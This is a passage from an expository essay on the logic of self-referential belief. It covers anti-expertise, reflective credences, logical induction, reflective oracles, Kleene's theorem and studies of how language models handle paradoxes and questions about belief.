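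Egan and Elga also prove bounds on how mistaken one can reasonably take oneself to be about a whole subject. A simple bound of this kind follows from coherence and certain, accurate knowledge of one's own credences. If Ann's credence in a claim is x, she expects a squared error of

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

which is never more than 0.25. So she can't expect her average error over any set of claims to exceed 0.25, the score she would get by answering "50 percent" every time. Nor can she be more than 50 percent confident that her average error is 0.5 or higher. A real anti-expert can do far worse. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in one falsehood after another has an average error of 0.81.

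A bad record can still give Ann reason to revise her beliefs. Egan and Elga imagine a geologist who learns that Professor Z is nearly always wrong about geology, and then discovers that she is Professor Z. They think she should change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* contains the objection that if she admits only that she *was* an anti-expert, she seems to have no reason to revise what she thinks now. This seems too strong, because if most of the geological claims she accepted this morning were false, that is evidence against those claims, whoever accepted them.

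But revising her opinions can't help Ann with L. She can prove that L is true exactly when her credence in it is below 0.5, so she must be certain that she is wrong about L. Egan and Elga hold that counting oneself an anti-expert "must involve either incoherence or poor access to one's own beliefs", and they advise against it. Ann can't take that advice for L, because she can prove that she is an anti-expert about it, so she must accept one or the other.

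Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, argues against the assumption that a rational person is certain of her own credences. People can be wrong about how confident they are, so even an ideal reasoner would need evidence that she was immune to such mistakes, and that evidence could hardly justify certainty. In his example, psychologists tell him that he, like many people, probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should take them seriously, but even if he does have that credence, he should put the chance at less than one in a million. He would then be right to regard a credence he may well have as at least a hundred times too high.

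Christensen still thinks Egan and Elga have noticed something real. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that his credence in sun tomorrow is 0.8, and thinks that if it is, the probability of sun is only 0.6. Coherence then requires his credence in sun to be between 0.54 and 0.64, so it can't be 0.8. The better he knows his credences, the less room he has to disapprove of them. How much room approximate self-knowledge leaves is a separate question.

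*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) describes cases where counting oneself an anti-expert makes a real person more rational. These cases are compatible with Egan and Elga's mathematics, since real people are neither coherent nor certain of their credences, but they do count against the claim that it is never rational to count oneself an anti-expert.

A person can also distrust her own way of forming beliefs. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, imagines a philosophy student who becomes less confident whenever better-qualified people disagree with her. Some of them then persuade her that losing confidence for this reason is irrational. She keeps doing it because she expects to be wrong more often if she stops. Christensen argues that it can be rational to hold beliefs that one thinks are irrational, although he doesn't think expected accuracy can justify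 this in general. The student's credences may be coherent. They conflict only with her opinion of how she ought to form them.

### What a system could honestly report

Suppose a user asks a system whether it believes N, and an honest answer is one that matches what the system believes about its own belief. If Caie is right, it is unsettled whether the system believes that it believes N, and also whether it believes that it doesn't. So it is unsettled whether "yes" would be honest, and the same goes for "no". "It is unsettled whether I believe N" looks like a better answer, provided the system firmly believes it. But the same kind of answer fails for the sentence "I do not determinately believe this sentence", because a system that accepted that its belief in the sentence was unsettled could infer that the sentence was true.

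A user might instead ask whether N is true. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* raises the general problem with the sentence "Frida is tall". Suppose someone is certain that this sentence is neither determinately true nor determinately false. Should they reject it, suspend judgment or be moderately confident in it? Until we know which attitude is appropriate, we don't know what an honest report of it would be.

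On Leonard's view, the system has a definite state to report but may not be able to report it consistently. Suppose it doesn't believe N and hasn't noticed. It can't honestly answer "I don't believe N", because it has no such belief about itself. It could instead answer "I have no view on whether I believe N". But if it accepts that answer and knows that it draws obvious conclusions, it can reason, "If I believed N, I would have concluded that I don't believe N. I have no view on that, so I don't believe N." It now has a view, which is equivalent to N.

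The system can always honestly assert that N is true if the system doesn't believe N and false if it does. It can prove this and has no reason to doubt it. A user who has some other way of finding out whether the system believes N can then work out whether N is true.

Incoherent credences are easier to report. A system with a credence of 0.5 in L and 1 in not-L can honestly answer "50 percent" when a user asks how likely L is and "100 percent" when asked how likely L is to be false. The user can infer from the first answer alone that L is false, but may take the two answers together for a mistake or a lie. Ren and colleagues' test of honesty records "no belief" when a model's answers to related questions conflict, so a test that uses this rule could miss a credence that the system has.

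A user might also ask whether the system is usually wrong about some subject. A coherent system that knows its own credences can't say that it expects its present opinions to be less accurate than answering "50 percent" to every question, even if they are. Its reassurance is therefore poor evidence, since an unreliable system of this kind would give the same reassurance. If the system has a record showing that most of its earlier answers on the subject were wrong, it can honestly report that, and the report is much more informative.

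## Fourth response: allow small errors in self-knowledge

Ann's trouble with L, the sentence "My credence in L is below 0.5", depends on her knowing her own credence exactly. If she knows that it is exactly 0.5, she can see that L is false and should lower her credence, which would make L true. But if she knows it only to within a tiny margin, she can't tell whether it is slightly below 0.5, and therefore whether L is true, so 0.5 is a reasonable credence in L.

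The case for allowing small errors is strong. If Ann can only believe a sentence or not, any mistake about her own state is a complete one, but if she has credences, the mistake can be as small as we like. She keeps her whole language, ordinary logic and coherent credences, and gives up only infinite precision about herself, which nobody seems to need. For example, a person who is about 70 percent sure of rain loses nothing by not knowing the hundredth decimal place of that credence.

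### Credences about credences

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out the idea in a 2013 draft. They claim that a language can't contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose workshop produced the result, included an excerpt in its announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

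Let Cr(p) be Ann's actual credence in p, and let Cr(⌜p⌝) be the expression she uses to talk about it. Ideally, she would be certain that her credence lies in some range exactly when it does:

a < Cr(p) < b if and only if Cr(a < Cr(⌜p⌝) < b) = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide to the draft, explains why this is impossible. Let G be "My credence in G is below 1". If Ann's credence in G is below 1, she is certain that it is below 1. That is what G means, so her credence in G is 1. If her credence in G is 1, she is certain that it is below 1, so by the other half of the principle it is below 1.

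Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only one direction:

If a < Cr(p) < b, then Cr(a < Cr(⌜p⌝) < b) = 1.

If Ann's credence in rain is 0.62, she is certain that it lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and also between 0.619 and 0.621. A slightly weaker converse follows: if she gives nonzero credence to the claim that her credence lies between a and b, endpoints included, then it does. So she can be wrong about whether her credence is above or below a number only when it equals that number.

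Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates the scheme with a sentence like this one:

> W: My credence in W is below 0.3.

1. Suppose Ann's credence in W is below 0.3, say 0.29. Then she is certain that it is below 0.3. This is what W means, so her credence in W is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose it is above 0.3, say 0.31. Then she is certain that it is above 0.3, so she is certain that W is false. Her credence in W is then 0, which is also a contradiction.
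3. So her credence in W is exactly 0.3.

Ann can't be certain that her credence in W is exactly 0.3. If she were, she would be certain that W is false, and her credence in it would be 0. She is certain that her credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 30 percent confident that it is below 0.3. An outsider who knows her exact credence can see that W is false, because 0.3 is not below 0.3.

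Ann's state of mind is a little odd because she is certain that her credence is within a tenth of 0.3, within a hundredth, within a thousandth, and so on for every such fraction, without being certain that it is exactly 0.3. Under countable additivity, a standard rule of probability theory, certainty about each of these claims implies certainty about all of them together, and so about the exact value. Ann's credences therefore have to violate that rule.

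The error can also matter more than its size suggests. The same argument, applied to G, shows that Ann's credence in G must be exactly 1. She is wrong about her credence by less than any fraction one could name, but she is completely certain of G, which is false. This is awkward for the draft's conclusion that Tarski's theorem holds, in a way, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision.

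### Why such credences exist

The argument about W shows what Ann's credence would have to be if she satisfied the principle, but not that anyone can satisfy it for every sentence at once. Christiano and his co-authors use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that this is possible. A fixed point here is a complete set of credences that describes itself correctly, in the sense of the one-way principle.

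For any set of credences C, consider all the coherent sets of credences that are certain of the right ranges for C. What they can say about W depends on C:

- If C gives W less than 0.3, they all give W a credence of 1.
- If C gives W more than 0.3, they all give it 0.
- If C gives W exactly 0.3, they can give it anything from 0 to 1.

On a graph, this is a high line that drops vertically to a low line at 0.3. A fixed point lies on the diagonal, where the credence described equals the credence held, and the diagonal crosses the vertical drop at 0.3. If the principle also settled what happens at exactly 0.3, the graph would have a gap instead of a drop, and the diagonal would pass through it. This is why the principle is worded "strictly between". Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point for all sentences together.

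The proof shows that a suitable set of credences exists but gives no way to compute one. Yudkowsky listed finding such a method as work still to do before the scheme could help in designing AI systems.

Ann also can't be certain of the principle itself because, as the walkthrough notes, that certainty leads to a contradiction. For example, if Ann were certain of the principle and of her own coherence, she could go through the three steps above, conclude that her credence in W is exactly 0.3, and become certain that W is false. So her knowledge of her credences is nearly perfect, but she can't be certain that it is. This is another form of the second response's limit on self-trust.

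### A market that prices sentences

Logical induction, a method from 2016, does come with a program. It addresses uncertainty about mathematical facts, which coherent credences don't allow for. A perfectly coherent reasoner is at least as sure of every mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, but a real reasoner may have no idea whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to how a real reasoner should assign probabilities.

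*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats credences as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. A slow process publishes theorems one after another. Programs called traders buy and sell shares, and they can profit from patterns that the prices don't reflect. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited profit while risking a limited amount.

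The traders have to respond smoothly to prices. For example, they can't buy heavily at 79.99 cents and buy nothing at 80. Each day the program combines a growing collection of traders, with limits on their budgets, into one trader and looks for prices at which that trader can't make money however the sentences turn out. Suitable prices can be described by a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. Because the trader responds smoothly, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices need no further adjustment. A brute-force search finds prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from its trades on day n, or one dollar over all time.

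A logical inductor's language can describe its own prices. Suppose that an efficient program supplies a new sentence each day, and we ask the inductor whether today's price for that sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8. We can choose a margin that shrinks towards zero as the days pass. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

- when the price is inside the range by more than the margin, the inductor's credence that it is inside approaches 1;
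- when the price is outside the range by more than the margin, that credence approaches 0.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is very close to 0.6 or 0.8. It also describes what the inductor learns over a long series of questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer about any one sentence on any one day.

A second theorem covers paradoxical sentences. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "The price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The same holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 100 cents.

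They explain this with an example in which a friend has a brain scanner that can read your credences very precisely. The friend asks how confident you are that your credence in this very claim will be below 80 percent at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become very confident that it will be, your credence rises above 80 percent, which would make the claim false, so you should become less confident. If you become confident that the claim is false, your credence falls, and you have reason to raise it. As 10 a.m. approaches, your credence moves closer and closer to 80 percent, until you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that number.

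Traders push the price in the same way, buying below 80 cents and selling above. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on. It must also look 80 percent likely to be below 80 cents, since otherwise a share would be worth more or less than its price. So, unlike W, these sentences are often true, and the proportion of true ones keeps returning to about 80 percent as the series goes on. Once a day is over, anyone with enough computing power can work out that day's price and therefore whether that day's sentence is true.

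Gradual learning also weakens the limits on believing that a theory is consistent. Suppose the inductor's theorems come from Peano arithmetic, and that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1 as n grows. But its credence that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction does not approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a limited form of trust in the inductor's later credences.

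### Oracles that toss a coin

A different approach puts the uncertainty into the answers to questions about a program's behaviour. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with games such as Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. If each player could predict the other's definite choice, whichever player was losing would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable.

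In this field, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. One can ask a reflective oracle whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then does the opposite, returning 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

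- If x is less than 0.5, the program returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer "yes", so x is 1, a contradiction.
- If x is greater than 0.5, the program returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer "no", so x is 0, a contradiction.
- If x is 0.5, the program returns 1 exactly half the time. This is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

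*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) works through a similar example and also finds that the oracle has to toss a fair coin. The coin is fair only because the threshold is 0.5. If the program asked about 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 20 percent of the time, so that the program returned 1 with probability 0.8.

A program can use the oracle to find a probability as precisely as it likes by narrowing the range one threshold at a time. It gets random answers only if it asks about the exact value. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for all programs that are certain to finish. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a definition that also covers programs that may run forever, by dividing the probability that a program never finishes between the outputs 0 and 1.

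Kusum explains what the randomness achieves by comparing reflective oracles with ordinary ones. Suppose we want a predictor that does about as well as every hypothesis in some large class. In the standard theory, computing its forecasts takes more power than the hypotheses have. We could add an oracle to supply this power, but then there are more hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger class needs a still stronger oracle, much as Tarski needed a series of languages to define truth. With a reflective oracle, the series stops at the first step because the best predictor belongs to the class it competes with. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use the same property to construct an agent that predicts its own choices.

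### Axioms for credence without levels

The constructions so far start with a system and ask what it knows about itself. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, start with rules. "Typefree" means that there are no levels, so a single predicate, "Ann's credence in x is y", applies even to sentences that contain it. Their basic theory includes a standard theory of the rational numbers and the following principles:

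- Each credence is a single number from 0 to 1.
- Ann is certain of a purely mathematical sentence exactly when it is true.
- Her credence in "p or q" is at least her credence in p and at least her credence in q.
- Her credence in "p or q" is her credence in p plus her credence in q, minus her credence in "p and q".
- Her credence in "not p" is 1 minus her credence in p.
- If the theory proves p, Ann is certain of p (necessitation).

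The theory doesn't include factivity, because someone can be certain of something false. Montague's argument therefore doesn't apply. The theory is consistent, because all its theorems hold under an interpretation that uses only the ordinary whole numbers.

Cieśliński and colleagues then ask which principles about self-knowledge one can add as further axioms.

| Principle | Consistent as an axiom? |
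|---|---|
| If Ann is certain of p, she is certain that she is. | No |
| If Ann is not certain of p, she is certain that she isn't. | No |
| If Ann is certain that she is not certain of p, then she isn't. | No |
| If Ann is certain that she is certain of p, then she is. | Yes |
| On the supposition that her credence in p is a, her credence in p is a. | No |

The last principle fails for G, although the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought it should be uncontroversial. On the supposition that Ann's credence in G is 1, G is false, so her credence in G given that supposition should be 0, but the principle requires it to be 1. She can avoid this conflict only by giving the supposition itself credence 0. But the supposition is equivalent to "not G", so she is then certain of G. The theory has now proved that her credence in G is 1, and by necessitation she is certain of that, which contradicts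 her giving it credence 0.

Each "no" in the table depends on necessitation, which makes Ann certain of any principle that becomes an axiom. Some of these principles might still be true of her if she weren't certain of them. The 2013 principle can't be an axiom here either, for the same reason that Ann couldn't be certain of it. With small margins of error, a system can know its own credences very well, but it can't endorse the general rule that it knows them this well.

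Cieśliński and colleagues also study a version with countable additivity, the rule that Ann had to violate in the case of W. This version is consistent, but there is a property for which it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each whole number, and also proves that some whole number lacks it. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the version without countable additivity.

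### The price of a small error

None of these constructions is close to practical use. The 2013 proof doesn't provide credences that anyone could compute. Garrabrant and colleagues' program can run, but they call it "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and they have only poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear. The theorem about self-knowledge guarantees that the errors shrink towards zero, but they could stay large for as long as anyone is likely to wait.

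*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that no program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering "yes", instead of asking it for an answer, and use that number to do the opposite with certainty. A program can approach at least one reflective oracle through a series of better and better guesses, but someone watching the guesses would never know how close they were. Wyeth and colleagues describe such approximations as reaching "arbitrary but unknown precision".

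A more basic problem appears when a user asks a yes-or-no question. Suppose a system satisfies the 2013 principle, and believing a sentence means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it. "This system does not believe this sentence" then means that the system's credence in the sentence is below 0.9. By the argument for W, that credence is exactly 0.9, so the system does believe the sentence, and the sentence is false. But because the sentence says that the system doesn't believe it, the system is also 90 percent confident that it doesn't. If a user asks whether it believes the sentence, the answer it considers most probable is "no". That answer is false, but it counts as honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition.

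If belief instead requires a credence *above* 0.9, the system's credence is still 0.9 and its honest answer is still "no", but the answer is now true. Whether the system reports its belief correctly therefore depends on whether a credence of exactly 0.9 counts as belief, which nobody would normally bother to decide. The user can avoid the problem by asking for a number, because "very close to 90 percent" is honest and true on either definition.

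## Do theorems about ideal reasoners apply to language models?

Ann draws every conclusion that follows from her beliefs, which no language model does. Whether the paradoxes still apply to language models depends on what the proofs assume.

### Checking the assumptions

Apart from self-trust and positive introspection, Thomason's theorem assumes that Ann has a definite set of beliefs, that they include arithmetic, that she has a predicate for what she believes, and that her beliefs are closed and consistent. Language models easily meet the assumptions about arithmetic and the predicate. They accept the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, and they work in English, where "everything I believe" is an ordinary phrase. It would be hard to confine a system trained on English to regular sentences.

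It is less clear that a model has a definite set of beliefs. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) gave logic puzzles to four open models and later reran some of the puzzles. The models always chose the most probable next word, with no random sampling. The only difference was that the computer handled the puzzles one at a time instead of in batches, but only 175 of 256 answers stayed the same. If a belief is whatever a model answers, it is hard to say what these models believed about the other 81 puzzles. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models gave much steadier answers.

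The theorems can be applied to what a particular model believes at one moment, given a particular prompt, because they don't require beliefs to last. But "believes" has to keep the same meaning throughout the proof, which is harder to ensure when a user asks in one conversation about a belief the model expressed in another.

Closure clearly fails. Bae also wrote each puzzle in two logically equivalent forms, and the models solved 32 percent in one form and 18 percent in the other. A reasoner whose beliefs were closed would have done equally well on both. Consistency fails too, but because closure fails, a contradiction need not affect the model's other beliefs. A contradiction makes Ann believe everything because she draws every conclusion from it. A model that draws few conclusions can contradict itself about a puzzle and still tell a user correctly when the train leaves.

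This defence is weaker than it looks, because the proofs use closure for only a few short steps. In Thomason's proof, three of the six lines depend on it, and each is an easy inference. A model doesn't have to be an ideal reasoner to accept them when a user points them out. The defence also relies on faults that developers are trying to remove. But a system could reason well about everything users normally ask and still fail to draw one particular conclusion about a diagonal sentence.

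### Belief that isn't ideal

In *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief* (2001), Cross proved an impossibility result similar to Thomason's without assuming closure or idealising belief in any other way. One way to get such a result is to use a predicate for whatever follows from a person's beliefs, whether or not the person has worked it out. Cross used a similar predicate for knowledge, knowledge-plus, in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure* (2001).

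Let us say that Ann is committed to a sentence if it follows from some single sentence that she believes. In symbols, C(x) means ∃y(B(y) ∧ I(y, x)). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that means "Ann is committed to the falsity of this sentence", so that arithmetic proves D ↔ C(⌜¬D⌝). Now let A be one long sentence that combines the axioms of Robinson arithmetic with

C(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D.

This last part is a single instance of self-trust. It means that if Ann is committed to the falsity of D, then D is false. The argument makes two assumptions about her:

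- Ann believes A.
- Ann believes that she believes A.

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Suppose that A is true. If D were true, Ann would be committed to ¬D, and by the last part of A, D would be false. So A implies ¬D.
2. Step 1 is a finite derivation, so arithmetic can confirm it: I(⌜A⌝, ⌜¬D⌝).
3. If Ann believes A, it follows that she is committed to ¬D. This is what D means, so D is true.
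4. So A and "Ann believes A" can't both be true. She believes both, so her beliefs contradict one another.

Ann doesn't have to follow this argument or draw any conclusion. The first assumption alone makes her wrong, because once she believes A, D is true and the last part of A is false.

A language model therefore can't avoid the problem just by reasoning poorly, but it can avoid it by not believing A. A model that accepts that it makes mistakes has no general reason to think that whatever follows from one of its beliefs is true, so the modesty of the second response is easier to recommend to a fallible system than to an ideal one. Believing A also has a milder consequence than in Thomason's theorem, because a model that never puts the two beliefs together just has one more inconsistency among many.

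### A program that contains its own description

None of these results prevents a system from having a complete description of itself. This might seem impossible, since the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. But the following line of Python, a common programming language, prints exactly itself:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line. The program uses it twice, as the pattern to fill in and as the text that fills the gap. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares such programs with a self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed in the late 1940s. The machine carries a tape that describes the rest of it. It follows the tape to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches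 the copy.

The general result is Kleene's second recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. Programs have numerical codes, just as sentences do. The theorem concerns any computable function f that turns the code of one program into the code of another:

> There is a program e that behaves exactly like the program f(e).

The proof resembles that of the diagonal lemma.

1. Let s(x) be the code of a program that works in two stages. It first runs program x on the number x. It then treats the result as the code of a program and runs that program on whatever input the user supplied.
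2. A computer can calculate f(s(x)) from x, so some program does this. Call it m.
3. Let e be s(m). In its first stage, e runs m on m and gets f(s(m)), which is f(e). In its second stage, it runs f(e). So e behaves like f(e).

Let f(x) be a program that starts with x in its memory and then does whatever we like with it. The theorem gives a program e that behaves as if it had started with its own code in memory. It can count its own symbols, search its own instructions or simulate its own first thousand steps.

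A language model can't simulate its whole run before it answers, because the run would include the simulation and so be longer than itself. No general method can predict what every program will do, either. Suppose a program P could always predict correctly whether a given program prints "yes". By Kleene's recursion theorem, we could write a program that obtains its own code, runs P on it, and then prints "no" if P predicts "yes" and "yes" otherwise, so P would be wrong about that program. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues prove that for systems that rewrite themselves, no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

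The undecidability results show that no single method can work out what every program will do, but we can understand many particular programs completely. A language model with a limit on the length of its answers always stops, so we can find out what it will answer by running it. These results don't apply to that question. They would matter for a system that had to predict arbitrary programs, including ones that do the opposite of what it predicts.

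### From Kleene's theorem to present models

Zhang and colleagues define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and choose changes to them. They prove that complete, directed control over one's own modifications requires a design like von Neumann's, with a working body and a description of that body. They conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires the same design. They think current language models show only "quasi-introspection", which is partial and unreliable.

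They acknowledge that this verdict doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The theorem proves that some programs have complete descriptions of themselves, which is no evidence that a particular program lacks one. The verdict therefore depends on claims about how models are built, which are much less certain than the mathematics.

A computer stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as a finite string of bits that a program can copy exactly. This counts against the claim that a model could describe its weights only approximately because they are numerical rather than symbolic. Lack of access is a more serious obstacle. The weights are far too large to fit into the text a model can read at once, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can inspect or control them.

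They also claim that true introspection requires unlimited recursion, which a single pass through a transformer, the usual design for a language model, can't perform. But their construction requires only a fixed number of steps, and a model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes. They accept that making many passes partly avoids the limit, but reply that the model is then working on its own words, not on the process that produced them. Experiments on introspection are more relevant to that reply than the theorem is.

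Some of Zhang and colleagues' evidence has also weakened. They cite an early version of Bae's study, in which paradoxical prompts seemed to make a model's attention collapse. Attention determines which earlier words the network draws on. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, which compares closely matched prompts, the spread of attention changed by only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the direction varied between models.

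Even if Zhang and colleagues are right about self-improvement, reporting a belief honestly may require much less self-knowledge. A system that can redesign any part of itself needs a description of every part, but a person can know that she thinks the shop is shut without knowing anything about her neurons.

### Incompleteness and larger models

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, applies the older theorems directly to a growing series of generative models, each containing a formal theory in which it reasons. Majumdar assumes that every theory is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list. J. Barkley Rosser's strengthened version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then implies that each theory has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. By Löb's theorem, no theory in the series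 can show in general that whatever it proves is true. Majumdar concludes that every model in the series, however large, leaves some logical tasks unsolved.

This is correct if solving a sentence means proving or refuting it in the model's theory. But Majumdar also defines solving a task more broadly, as producing a valid answer, and infers that a sentence unsolved in the narrow sense is unsolved in the broad one. That doesn't follow, because a model might give the right answer on other grounds, as mathematicians do for the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic.

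The next theory in the series can settle the unsolved sentence by including it as an axiom. To find one sentence that no theory in the series can prove or refute, we have to assume that a single program could list the axioms of all the theories. Rosser's theorem then applies to the theories taken together.

It is also unclear what the formal theory inside a language model would be. If it consists of everything the model would assert, it is almost certainly inconsistent, and Rosser's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent theories. Poggiolesi similarly points out that attempts to solve the Knower paradox by treating knowledge as proof deal with a mathematical knower, not an ordinary one. Majumdar's result applies to a system that answers only when it has a proof in one fixed, consistent theory. Such a system can't settle every question of arithmetic or prove its own reliability. A person who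 worked that way would have the same limits, but neither limit prevents anyone from saying honestly what they believe.

Majumdar's theorem about diminishing returns assumes that newer models never lose an ability. The share of tasks they solve then can't fall, and it can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. This argument uses no results from mathematical logic, and it is compatible with a jump from 10 percent to 90 percent next year.

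### Circular sentences with a solution

Models also make mistakes about self-reference that have nothing to do with these limits. Consider three statements:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

The statements refer to one another in a circle, so we can't work out whether any of them is true by following the references. But if we try all eight combinations of true and false, exactly one is consistent, with A and B true and C false. So the statements aren't paradoxical.

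Bae tested whether models can tell the difference. The main comparison used 56 systems of four to six statements, each with exactly one solution. The models had to classify one statement in each system as true, false, underdetermined or inconsistent. "Inconsistent" meant that the system had no solution, so that answer was always wrong. Each circular system had two twins with the same solution. In the grounded twin, Bae replaced the references that closed a circle with the word TRUE or FALSE, so that following the remaining references settled every statement. The constraint twin expressed the same conditions as a list of requirements on bits, without mentioning truth.

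| Version | Correct answers | "Inconsistent" compared with the circular version |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | – |
| Grounded twin | 72% | 31.0 percentage points less often |
| Constraint twin | 18% | 36.4 percentage points less often |

The constraint twins were the hardest to solve, yet models called them inconsistent least often, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect. Unusual wording doesn't explain it either, because the gap was 37.1 points when Bae compared the circular systems with grounded ones whose text was about equally predictable to each model. The gap also remained when the systems described registers that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false.

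The models seem to have relied more on whether a system looked paradoxical than on whether it was contradictory. On 36 other systems, none of which had a solution, they correctly answered "inconsistent" 64 percent of the time in the circular version but only 16 percent in the constraint version.

Bae also tested whether the models encoded the answer internally before they began to reply. A probe trained on true and false sums distinguished true from false answers for the grounded twins, scoring 0.69 to 0.85 depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.44 to 0.51 for the circular systems. It was also close to chance for the constraint twins, at 0.52 to 0.60, so the lack of a detectable answer can't by itself explain why the models reported a contradiction. Bae concludes that the models treat references to truth as contradictory when following them doesn't determine what is true.

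The philosopher Saul Kripke called a sentence grounded if its truth or falsity can be worked out starting from the facts. Bolander's proof that regular sentences are safe depends on a similar idea. But a sentence can lack grounding without leading to a contradiction, and the models sometimes confused the two. For example, one model correctly labelled every liar sentence inconsistent, but gave the same label to "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false", which is just false because it asserts a contradiction.

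The effect ranged from 57.1 points in Gemma-2-9B to 11.6 in two of the other models, and in one of those two it wasn't statistically significant. All four models are much weaker than the best current ones, and the puzzles were about truth, not belief. Still, the results give users a reason to check whether a question about a model's own beliefs is really paradoxical when the model refuses to answer it on those grounds.

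### Confusing belief with truth

Reports about belief can also go wrong without any circularity. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 language models questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is always yes. The models got it right 92.1 percent of the time when p was true, but only 54.4 percent when p was false. When a user said they believed that "octothorpe" is another name for the % symbol, GPT-4o answered "no" on the grounds that the word refers to #. The models did better with other people's beliefs, at 80.7 percent.

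These models treated the user's belief as factive, as if people could believe only true things. Knowledge is factive, but Suzgun and colleagues found that the models didn't reliably apply the principle that whatever is known is true, especially in nested cases such as "James knows that Mary knows that p".

The models in that study are now old, but Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found the same weakness in ten open models, including some from 2026. They used 1,000 of the original statements, half of them false, with 18 ways of expressing belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

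Nguyen and Salim then looked at the models' written reasoning. On false claims, the models were right 25.1 percent of the time when they checked the facts and 75.8 percent when they didn't. Since the wording of a question might affect both the checking and the answer, they also varied the instructions. With four common expressions, including "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3 percent without any instruction, 80.7 percent with instructions that forbade fact-checking, and 37.2 percent with instructions that required it. So the models could usually answer the question, but they tended to answer whether the claim was true instead.

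A system can reasonably find out what it believes by checking the facts, though this is a poor way to find out what a user believes. When someone asks Ann whether she thinks the shop is shut, she considers the shop and its opening hours rather than searching her memory for a belief. If she concludes that it is shut, she can honestly answer "yes". The method fails for "This system does not believe this sentence", because the system can't check whether that sentence is true without already knowing whether it believes it.

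## Can a system rely on what it will conclude later?

Ann is going to hear the weather forecast tonight. She thinks it equally likely that the forecast will leave her 60 percent confident of rain tomorrow or only 20 percent confident. Her credence in rain now should be the average of the two:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

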